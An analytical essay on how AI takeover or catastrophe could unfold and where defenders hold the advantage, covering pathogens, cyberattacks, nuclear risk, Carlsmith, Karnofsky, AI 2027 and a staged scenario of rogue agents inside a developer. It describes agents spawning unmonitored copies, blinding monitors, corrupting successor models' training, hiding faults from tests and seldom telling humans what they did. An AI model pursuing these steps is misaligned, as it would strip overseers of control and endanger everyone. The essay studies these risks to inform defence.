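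Jedlička objects that the people in these scenarios hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. This history makes it unlikely that people would slide quietly into irrelevance. But the machine-breakers lost, even though the authorities had to rely on human soldiers to stop them. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security force would hold off a revolution. If they are right, resistance has its best chance while governments still need people to enforce their decisions.

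Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with a better understanding of what is going wrong and with powerful AI to help. This is less reassuring because changing course gets harder over time. As institutions depend more on AI, it becomes harder to take work back from it, and fewer people know how to do that work. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that accounts of the problem tend to assume a society that still thinks and functions well enough to deal with it. Governments could check part of this assumption fairly cheaply by running a tax office or a supply depot without AI for a day each year and seeing what stops working.

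## Attacks that a later shutdown cannot undo

Shutting down an AI stops only the harm that needs the AI to keep acting. It ends an extortion campaign, because nothing is left to send the emails. It doesn't repair a wrecked power transformer or stop a released pathogen from spreading from person to person. Even if defenders shut down the AI a day after the release, they still have to fight the outbreak. The claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once is therefore weak for extortion but strong for a pathogen.

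The times in this table are rough estimates for an attacker that has finished its preparations.

| Attack | How fast the harm arrives | Physical steps it needs | What defenders can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords or records | Seconds to hours | None | Replace the passwords; nobody can recall personal records |
| Cyberattack on power, water or hospitals | Minutes to days | None, if the controls are on a network | Restore backups and run plants by hand; broken equipment may take years to replace |
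| Release of a pathogen | Weeks to months | Laboratory work, materials and a release | Detect it, slow its spread, treat the sick, develop vaccines |
| Nuclear launch | Under an hour | Control of guarded weapons, or of the people who command them | Shelter and feed survivors, stop further launches |

An AI acting alone can do the most in computer networks, where people can usually repair the damage. Attacks that nobody can undo need laboratories, weapons or helpers, which add steps to the plan and give more people a chance to notice it.

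### How much AI helps in a laboratory

An AI cannot do laboratory work itself, so a biological attack would depend on how well it can guide people, at least until robots can do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such guidance. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and set them five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The rest had only the internet. Neither group received any training in laboratory skills beyond safety.

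Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a very large one is unlikely.

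Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques, such as how to hold a pipette.

These models are now more than a year old. A real attack could also be easier than the trial, because an AI attacker could pay trained biologists instead of coaching novices. But it could be harder in other ways, because the trial's participants had a free laboratory, no need to hide their work, and nothing dangerous to make or release.

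Anthropic's judgements of its newer models are more worrying. Its lower threshold covers models that could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and its higher one covers models that could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about both thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

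Outsiders have questioned how much the higher threshold captures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has narrowed it to whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold was from May 2026.

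The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic, because it used older models and most of its participants were novices who probably knew less than the person Anthropic has in mind. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be more informative than another written test. Meanwhile, the uncertainty is a good reason for strong safeguards, since withdrawing a model after someone has released a pathogen would not undo the release.

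### Defences that do not depend on the pathogen

Researchers have to identify a pathogen before they can develop a vaccine against it. Early detection, protective equipment and clean air can help before then.

An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies away if the average stays below one. Suppose the average starts at three. Ventilation and filters that halve transmission bring it down to 1.5, and masks that halve what remains bring it to 0.75. The outbreak then shrinks, even though each measure only halves transmission. As with rogue copies, defenders can suppress an outbreak without stopping every case.

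Early detection makes an outbreak much easier to contain. If cases double every four days, noticing the outbreak 20 days sooner means facing one thirty-second as many cases. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, which may reveal an outbreak before doctors see a pattern among their patients.

Protective equipment matters most for people whose work keeps others alive. An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of airborne particles in standard tests, but it protects less if it fits badly or isn't worn consistently. Reusable respirators would let staff at hospitals, power stations and waterworks keep working while everyone else stays at home. Governments have to buy this equipment in advance, because every country will want it at the same time.

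Cleaning the air with filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light reduces transmission from the first day of an attack, before anybody notices it, so an attacker can't defeat these measures just by delaying the alarm. They are hard to fund because a building's owner pays for them, while much of the benefit goes to people whom the occupants would otherwise have infected somewhere else.

These defences make a release more like a breach, in that the contest continues afterwards, but they can't undo the deaths that occur before transmission falls. A release in many places would also use up much of the time that early detection gains. Masks and air filters do little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

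### Cyberattacks and slow repairs

Lohn finds that cyberattacks have mostly had small, reversible effects, although this may be changing. One reason is that defenders can limit the damage in advance by keeping their most dangerous systems off the network. They don't connect nuclear weapons to the open internet, for example, because the risk outweighs any convenience. Such limits protect people even if nobody notices the attacker.

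The good record may also reflect restraint. States with the best hackers have been at relative peace with one another, and terrorists have lacked the skill to do much. A hostile AI could be both skilled and unrestrained. Lohn notes that cyberattacks could in principle poison water supplies or destroy generators. Giving more work to AI also makes recovery harder, because it replaces human operators, whom a hacker can't directly control, and can remove manual controls, as in a car without a steering wheel.

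According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. He finds this odd, though he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. That argument is stronger for an attack on one target than for an attack on many. A utility that loses a large transformer may be able to borrow a spare, but a country that lost fifty would have to wait for new ones, which often take more than a year to arrive from the factory. Whether people can reverse an attack depends partly on how many other victims need the same repair crews and parts.

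Some organisations are also much easier to attack than others. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ too few security staff and install fixes slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such firms have mostly escaped serious attacks because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to end that scarcity.

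WannaCry, a program that spread between computers by itself, shows how much damage slow repairs can allow. In 2017 it locked files on hundreds of thousands of machines and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Arresting its makers would not have stopped it, which makes it about as close as a cyberattack has come to a pathogen. But Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and an owner could install it far faster than a company can develop a vaccine.

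Staff at the credit agency Equifax fixed a known flaw within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in through it two months later, and Equifax didn't notice for another 76 days. By then the intruders had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Repairing the servers couldn't undo the theft, because the records included details such as dates of birth, which people can't change.

A 2026 campaign by a human attacker showed how little time organisations now have to fix flaws in their software. On 27 August the maker of PaperCut, which manages office printing, published a warning about flaws in the program. By 2 September the attacker, directing hundreds of AI agents, had broken into at least 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to GreyNoise's *AI-orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF*. At its fastest, the campaign reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An organisation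 whose policy was to install updates within two weeks could have updated more than a week too late.

GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of 12 victims' networks, taking between 5 and 144 minutes each time. The attacker hadn't yet followed up on many of the other victims, so this count may understate how many networks it could have taken over. Ordinary precautions still helped, and a commercial firewall stopped at least one attempt.

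Attackers that delegate to AI also make new kinds of mistake. The PaperCut attacker told its agents to avoid 28 countries, but they broke into organisations in several of them anyway. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a separate campaign in which the operator sent one instruction and left the agent to pick its own targets. The agent then made its own working files public, which gave investigators an unusually complete view of the operation. Such errors make it hard for an attacker to complete a long plan undetected.

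In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier warned in October 2025 that AI could shift a balance that had long favoured attackers, but he also imagined networks that would eventually find and repair their own flaws. Chauvin separates these effects more clearly in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, using evidence from 2026. He expects AI that searches for flaws to favour defenders eventually, because it lets them search nearly all their code for the first time. He guesses that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it examined. His expectation resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, in which defenders gain once both sides search thoroughly enough.

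The transition is the dangerous part because attackers can use every published fix to find the flaw it repairs, and many factories, utilities and household devices rarely or never get fixes. In 2025 about 4,000 newly published flaws had the most severe rating, while the US government added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Chauvin attributes most of that gap to attackers' lack of time, a shortage AI can relieve. He also expects AI to favour attackers in live intrusions for a long time.

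The 2026 evidence therefore indicates that attackers have gained more than defenders wherever repairs are slow. It is still unclear which side has gained more where organisations fix flaws within hours and watch their networks closely. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told company boards in June to act "in months, not years". Participants in the crisis exercises that Smith and colleagues ran had similar priorities: more resilient infrastructure, faster analysis of attacks and a detailed plan prepared beforehand.

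### Nuclear weapons and RAND's extinction study

A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and nobody can call it back. An AI would first have to get control of the weapons or deceive the people who command them. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* treats both as serious risks. Deception looks more worrying because it doesn't require breaking into isolated military computers.

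After a launch, the most valuable thing defenders could do is prevent retaliation. A government might hold back if it knew that an AI had caused the launch. But in July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to work out whose agents had attacked, and a president might have only minutes to decide.

Michael Vermeer, who led the extinction study and also wrote the RAND paper on last resorts, summarised the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could succeed and set aside whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species.

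Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Vermeer's team considered disease a plausible route to human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But the AI would also have to reach communities that cut themselves off once they understood the danger.

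The third route was to heat the planet. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. The effect would be close to irreversible, but the preparation would be very hard to hide. An AI would need a huge chemical industry working for it and would have to evade international monitoring throughout. Defenders who noticed in time could close the factories.

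Across these routes, Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse

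The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. It could not rule out extinction, because somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development because of its benefits. He recommends measures that would help in any case, including fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

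The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replies that the RAND study uses the wrong threshold, because an attacker can take control without killing everyone and then take as long as it likes to kill the rest. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. It also objects that RAND's researchers can't list every method open to something much cleverer than they are.

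A reader of the reply complained that it changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked about extinction. The objection is fair, but the Observatory is right that losing control would make extinction easier. The Rotterdam example supports a narrower point than the reply makes. The Netherlands lost its independence for five years, until foreign armies drove the Germans out. An AI would have lasting control only if no comparable force remained anywhere, which is much harder to achieve than frightening one government.

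### An attacker that still needs people

An AI that depended on people would harm itself by killing them, well before it had killed everyone. Its hardware would probably not run for long without staff, so it has good reason to wait until machines can replace them. Defenders can use that time, and they can watch for the replacements. Researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots could one day be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Robots good enough to maintain a power grid would remove one of the best reasons to expect restraint from such an AI.

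This dependence protects people much better against total destruction than against a limited attack, because an AI needs technicians but not everybody. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had control-room staff live on site so that the pandemic wouldn't stop their work, and governments would probably protect such people again. An AI might rely on that protection while an outbreak weakened everyone else. The risk would be considerable, because pathogens are hard to aim and technicians also need food, transport and a reason to come to work.

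It would be unwise to assume that AI systems value their own survival as most people do, and some might not care about it at all. If an AI's aim is to bring about some event, it may have no reason to survive afterwards, and a human attacker could deliberately give it a destructive aim. Some of OpenAI's agents were willing to sacrifice other agents' tasks for the group, though that is a long way from accepting the loss of every copy.

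The threat of shutdown and the need for technicians would not stop such an AI from starting a pandemic or a nuclear war. It would still have trouble causing extinction because, according to RAND, someone or something has to deal with the survivors. An AI that wanted everyone dead would have to keep itself running to do that, even if it did not otherwise value its survival. The heat-trapping gases are a partial exception, because once enough of them were in the atmosphere, the planet would keep warming after the AI and its hardware were gone.

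## Which asymmetry dominates in each catastrophe scenario

AI catastrophe scenarios differ greatly in how hard it would be to turn a breach into lasting control, partly because only some require the attacker to beat people who are fighting back.

### From misbehaviour to disempowerment

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the danger into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

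| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
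| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's estimates for the steps multiply to a total of about 5%. The first four multiply to 13.5%, and Carlsmith gave the next step, disempowerment, a 40% chance, so he thought people would probably still stop the AI from taking over even after it had done a trillion dollars of damage. If that step were 10%, the total would be 1.3%, and if it were 90%, the total would be 11.6%. Two people who agree about how developers will build AI and how it will behave can therefore differ ninefold on the total because they disagree about who would win the contest. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%.

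Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean people noticing that an AI is seeking power and preventing it from succeeding. For example, a lab that sees its model trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the model down. Easy corrections like this come long before a trillion dollars of damage, so they mostly reduce the fourth probability, and the 40% applies to attackers that have already got past them.

Humans could also lose power without any one AI planning the takeover, because many unconnected systems could together take power that none of them could take alone. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces Carlsmith's wording, in which the power-seeking adds up "in aggregate".

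Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, when people can still catch them, but doubts that these early incidents will be enough of a warning. A developer that penalises an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also give fewer warnings, whether or not they are safer, because they are better at judging when they would get caught. So if incidents stop for a year, developers may have solved the problem, or the AI may have become better at avoiding detection.

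*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes an earlier step in the argument. It objects that showing power to be useful to an AI isn't enough, because the AI must also care so little about the consequences that it would disempower all of humanity to get that power. This is a good reason to think an AI is less likely to attack, but it doesn't affect who would win if one did.

### The argument from numbers

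Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AI could win even if it were no cleverer than people, because there could be so many copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number is equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each computer.

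Karnofsky argues that if AI systems side with one another against humanity, what matters is how many of them there are compared with people. Having AI spread across many companies and governments wouldn't help in that case, though this is the usual reason given for why no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky assumes the systems coordinate and deliberately leaves open whether they would.

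Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face attack, says that in the records they studied, the agents hardly ever considered telling a human what was going on, and decided against it each time they did. Her interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that agents with the same underlying model and similar instructions will tend to make the same choice. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's premise as it applies to copies of one model. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether models from rival companies would cooperate, and the balance-of-power reply depends on whether they would.

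Karnofsky's numbers are also for copies running on computers that people provide. An escaped model starts with only the chips it can rent or steal, so in that scenario the defenders have the advantage in numbers.

### The many-to-one argument

The broader version of the single-success claim, also called the many-to-one argument, is that an attacker needs to win in only one field of conflict. Some writers state it as a theorem that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in a single field and winning there is enough for a takeover.

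That is true, but only because the theorem assumes that winning in one field can be sufficient. In most fields it probably isn't:

- **Hacking** gives an attacker control of machines until their owners disconnect and rebuild them. The owners also supply the electricity.
- **A pathogen** can kill enormous numbers of people, which nobody can undo, but it doesn't make the survivors obey. It may also kill the technicians that the attacker's own hardware needs.
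- **Persuasion** gives influence over people for as long as they stay persuaded and keep their jobs. Winning over a president is worth far more than winning over a million voters, but other people can still remove a president.
- **Blackmail** with a weapon of mass destruction works only while nobody can find the attacker or disarm it. North Korea's nuclear weapons help to protect it from invasion, but they haven't made other countries take its orders.

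The many-to-one argument is therefore strong for scenarios of irreparable harm and much weaker for scenarios of lasting control. An attacker that wants to rule has to turn a victory in one field into victories in the others, and defenders who are losing in one field can respond in another. Cannon made castles obsolete, for example, but countries went on defending their territory by other means.

AI development may be an exception, because success there could give an attacker what it needs in the other fields. An attacker that controlled how a leading company trained its models could make each new model better at hacking, persuasion and biology, and make all of them loyal to itself.

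### Rogue copies outside any developer

Copies have to take four steps to reach lasting control from outside: obtain a model's weights, find chips to run on, outlast attempts to remove them, and acquire something that people can't take back. For the last step, Karnofsky imagines an "AI headquarters" that officially belongs to human allies, so the police might not recognise the danger. The AI could build up weapons there until governments hesitated to attack it, as they already do with many small countries. It could also divide itself between several sites.

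The disadvantage of this plan is that people are likely to notice the headquarters while it is still weak, because its factories need deliveries, electricity and a great many chips. Once governments know about it, every further step is a contest with much stronger opponents, and holding them off takes much more than staying hidden from them.

Patel fears that rogue AI could one day be as hard to get rid of as the mosquitoes in Florida. That could easily turn out to be right, but persistence lets copies of the AI survive much sooner than it gives them power, and defenders can keep trying too. Defenders have the advantage unless a few surviving copies can do irreparable harm, a government shelters them, or they get help from inside a developer.

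Cotra thinks that at any given time, the most advanced systems inside AI companies are much more dangerous than open-weight models. She expects that by the time an open-weight model can carry out something like the Hugging Face attack, the companies' models will be capable of far worse.

### A rogue deployment inside a developer

In August 2026 Cotra wrote that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within six months. She told Patel that a dramatic improvement in companies' security could prevent this. Her scenario has roughly five stages:

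1. Agents get the kind of access an employee has and start perhaps 100 to 10,000 further agents that no human launched, with monitoring switched off.
2. They interfere with the systems that might expose them, including the AI that investigators use to read logs.
3. They recruit each new model as it finishes training, or alter its training data so that it is loyal to them.
4. The company hands more of its research and operations to these models, until the hidden group effectively controls it.
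5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's AI, which gives the group a way to seize physical power.

The attacker mostly has to avoid notice. It doesn't need to find its own chips or electricity, because the company supplies both, and it doesn't need to improve itself, because the company is spending billions to build its successors.

The developer's biggest advantage is that it can stop everything at once. Doing so would probably work at any of the first three stages, because the group would have nowhere else to run. But the developer has to know there is something to stop. Cotra points out that AI agents already make many careless mistakes, so an investigator who catches an agent giving a wrong answer will usually attribute it to carelessness. The evidence of sabotage would also be spread among thousands of pages of ordinary work.

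In July, agents that had just gained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems acted so conspicuously that OpenAI soon shut them down. Cotra doesn't find this very reassuring, because the agents hardly thought about people. They expected an automated scorer to check their work. If they had read that humans did the checking, she thinks they would probably have studied the humans just as thoroughly, for instance by reading the company's internal messages to see whether anybody had noticed them. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since the same models are quite good at understanding people when they work as chatbots.

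Time may help either side. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each month of finding a rogue deployment. The deployment then has a 28% chance of lasting a year and an 8% chance of lasting two, so waiting is dangerous for it. But if new recruits help it hide, so that the 10% halves every month, the developer has only about a 19% chance of ever finding it. These numbers are invented, but they show why the third stage matters so much. Until then, waiting adds to the deployment's risk of discovery, but afterwards it may make discovery less likely.

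Until the group of AI agents controls training, the developer can repeat its checks, and each new model gives the group another attempt. The developer should also learn from a failed attempt, provided it removes the cause as well as the agents. Once the group controls training, the developer may have no trustworthy model left to start again from.

Monitors from outside the company are an obvious remedy. Patel suggests that a model with a completely different origin would be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubts that open-weight models could keep the leading systems in check, because they will be so much less capable. But a weaker monitor could still do simple jobs, such as checking whether the electricity a company's chips are using matches the agents it thinks it is running, which people could do with very little AI.

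The last two stages are the most speculative. They require that the group stay hidden through repeated model changes and that every important army depend on the same compromised supplier or others like it. But the first stage isn't far beyond what agents did in July.

### A sudden strike by widely used AI

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a detailed story about how AI might take over. In the version that ends badly, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The model builds a successor loyal to itself, which becomes a trusted adviser to the government and runs a huge programme of robot factories. The successor then makes a secret deal with the Chinese AI, and the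 two countries replace both systems with a joint one, Consensus-1. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

People lose control well before the strike. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of keeping it. By the time of the strike in 2030, the AI runs the factories and has captured the governments, so the people it kills could no longer have stopped it.

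In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that a world capable of this could also clean its air, detect new pathogens within hours, and write software without the flaws that attackers rely on. He adds that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second strongest can install filters and sensors.

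Buterin admits that these defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the attacker doesn't control must run physical security. The attacker must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers with defence. To meet the third condition, Buterin wants people to have their own AI to check what they read. It would be enough to start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

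Buterin suggests that a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking, even if people wouldn't win the war cleanly. This makes sense for an AI that is getting most of what it wants, because an attack would put all of that at risk. The argument is weaker for a model that expects its developer to replace it next month and so has little to lose by attacking.

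Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that by 2028 there would be no independent second-best AI to install the filters. The leading companies would have merged with their rivals, driven them out of business or made deals with them. Almost all new technology would come from AI systems that were already working together, and they could neglect or sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. A country that hardened its power grid against hacking would still face an enormous robot army. But Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story.

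In the same discussion, Davidson asks why misaligned AI systems would side with each other instead of with people, when one defector could expose all the rest and people can offer it a reward through courts and contracts that they have other reasons to uphold. Lukas Finnveden replies that people probably wouldn't offer enough, even if doing so would save them. Davidson also suggests asking human experts to list the most promising defences and comparing their list with the AI's. Leaving out the best ideas would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo thinks such evidence would persuade a few employees but never produce a consensus to act.

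Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic where one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up, which is close to what *AI 2027* describes. Kokotajlo accepts that a trustworthy rival could prepare defences against any particular attack. They differ on whether such a rival will exist and how far behind it will be. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much and would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are four months behind, which falls in between, but a lead of a few months will matter much more if AI speeds up research. The rival must also be trustworthy, and companies that train their models in similar ways may all make the same mistake.

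This scenario favours the attacker only after it has absorbed its rivals and won people's trust. Against a world that still has independent defences, a sudden strike is a poor choice because it alerts everyone at once and may leave many of them able to respond. The AI 2027 team has turned to how people might avoid giving the attacker that advantage, in a July 2026 follow-up that *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list instead of another prediction.

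### Resilience and its limits

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the idea of a single decisive contest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advanced AI to spread slowly because organisations take years to change, and they think people can keep control of it without first solving alignment. They put most weight on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI.

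This is good advice for any contest that continues after the attacker's first success. It reduces the harm a shutdown does, and it works without anyone predicting which attack will come. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is extremely dangerous, countered that people rarely build defences in advance, which favours attackers. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He is right that resilience has to exist before the attack, and that few people want to pay for it.

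A more serious problem with relying on slow adoption is that a rogue deployment would start in the AI companies, which are the fastest adopters. That would be true even if hospitals and ministries took decades to hand their work to AI. Resilience also depends on recovery, and people don't start to recover from something they haven't noticed.

### People who seize power with AI

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that brilliance is less useful for long-term strategy than people assume. The further ahead anyone plans, the more the outcome depends on chance and other people's reactions. Similarly, a better computer improves tomorrow's weather forecast far more than next month's. An AI with a plan spanning years would also face people with powerful AI of their own, which they could use for shorter tasks with results they can check, such as writing secure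 software. AI might therefore be much better than humans at engineering but only slightly better at running a company.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army. Heads of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average as young men, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman conclude that raw intelligence is not what makes leaders successful. The scores are weak evidence for this, because running a company also takes experience and abilities that the test didn't measure. They could just as well suggest that intelligence helps, since these highly paid leaders scored well above average.

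A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* makes a stronger objection, that an AI can learn to plan far ahead even if its developer wants it only for short jobs. Suppose the developer rewards the AI for code that seems to work. Some versions will learn to hide faults from the tests. The developer later finds and penalises some of these tricks, but this can produce an AI that cheats only in ways nobody will ever discover, which requires it to think a long way ahead. The AI that people use for their defence may have the same problem and side with the AI it was meant to defend against.

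The essay also dates from the time of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, trained with reinforcement learning, kept a joint project going for days. That is still far short of the years Barak and Edelman had in mind, and their point about chance applies to any planner. An attacker can avoid this problem, though, by gathering money, access and allies and waiting for an opportunity instead of planning in detail.

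Edelman, commenting as benedelman, asks why an AI without superhuman foresight would be more likely to take over than people who use AI and have long-term aims. He adds that coordination and deterrence could stop either kind of attacker as long as it isn't much more capable than its opponents. Human plotters do have several advantages over an AI, since they can hold office, give lawful orders, and own the data centre that their opponents would want to shut down.

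To seize a government, human plotters first need sole control of a very capable AI, or one that others use but that is secretly loyal to them. They then need enough machines to replace the people who might refuse to help them take and keep power. The defenders' best protections are these refusals and divided command. Automation makes refusal ineffective, and hidden loyalties can defeat divided command if every commander's AI secretly obeys the same person.

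At present, the leaders of a failed coup usually lose their freedom or their lives, so they rarely get a second attempt, although other people may try later. Defenders can sometimes reverse a successful coup, but only until machines handle enforcement. The balance therefore depends more on how many human jobs the plotters' AI has already taken over than on how clever it is.

### A gradual handover

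Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and design vaccines, weapons and election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. They have no particular wish to help, and would take power if they saw a way to get more food by doing so. Many people would know this and use them anyway, because those who refused would lose their elections and fall behind their competitors. Each use would give the chimps a little more influence outside the laboratory.

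In a gradual handover, the AIs never need to revolt, because institutions come to depend on them instead of on people. *AI 2027* briefly shows this in 2029, when leaders and managers keep their roles only as a charade. If the AIs eventually revolted, the scenario would become a strike.

People can correct course in any year, but each year they have less to bargain with. Their best option is to act while employers and governments still need them, by securing laws on ownership, taxes and who makes final decisions, and by keeping enough people who know how to do the work. Competition prevents them from doing this. The handover is therefore a problem of agreement among people, and detecting rogue AI faster would do almost nothing to solve it.

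### Attackers that never face alert opponents

Rogue copies have to survive while people hunt them. If independent defenders remain, a sudden strike has to beat armies and hospitals that know they are under attack and adapt. A rogue deployment can get most of the way to control before anyone resists it, and a gradual handover involves no contest. Human plotters need to win only a short contest, perhaps over a few days, while their opponents are still working out what is happening.

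Whether an attacker alerts the defenders matters more than how strong it is, because almost all of the defenders' advantages have no effect until somebody decides to use them. Owning the data centre, having legal authority and being able to cut the power don't help while the people in charge think nothing is wrong. An attacker that goes unnoticed therefore avoids all of these obstacles, while a much stronger one would have to overcome them if it were detected.

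The AI in *AI 2027* has robots and biological weapons, but it succeeds mainly because it is useful, people want to believe it is safe, and a foreign rival gives them a reason to hurry. *AI 2027* says in its notes that the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Strength still matters, because a stronger AI will probably be better at staying hidden and people will be readier to hand work over to it. But general gains in AI ability help defenders too, if they know they are under attack. Developers who want to know how much danger they are in would therefore learn more from planting a harmless rogue deployment and timing how long their staff take to find it than from another test of their models' hacking ability.

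The table compares the five scenarios.

| Scenario | Steps to lasting control | Defenders' best lever | What disables it | Who may try again | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue copies outside any developer | Get weights and chips; outlast removal; gain allies; hold a site that people can't retake | Removing copies faster than they spread; controlling the supply of chips | A government that shelters them; paying customers; help from inside a developer | Both sides, unless copies can do irreparable harm | Defenders |
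| Rogue deployment inside a developer | Start hidden agents; blind the monitors; recruit new models; wait for others to depend on them | Stopping every run at once | Ignorance; compromised monitors; dependence on the company's AI | Attackers with each new model; the developer until it loses control of training | Attackers while hidden; defenders if they find it early |
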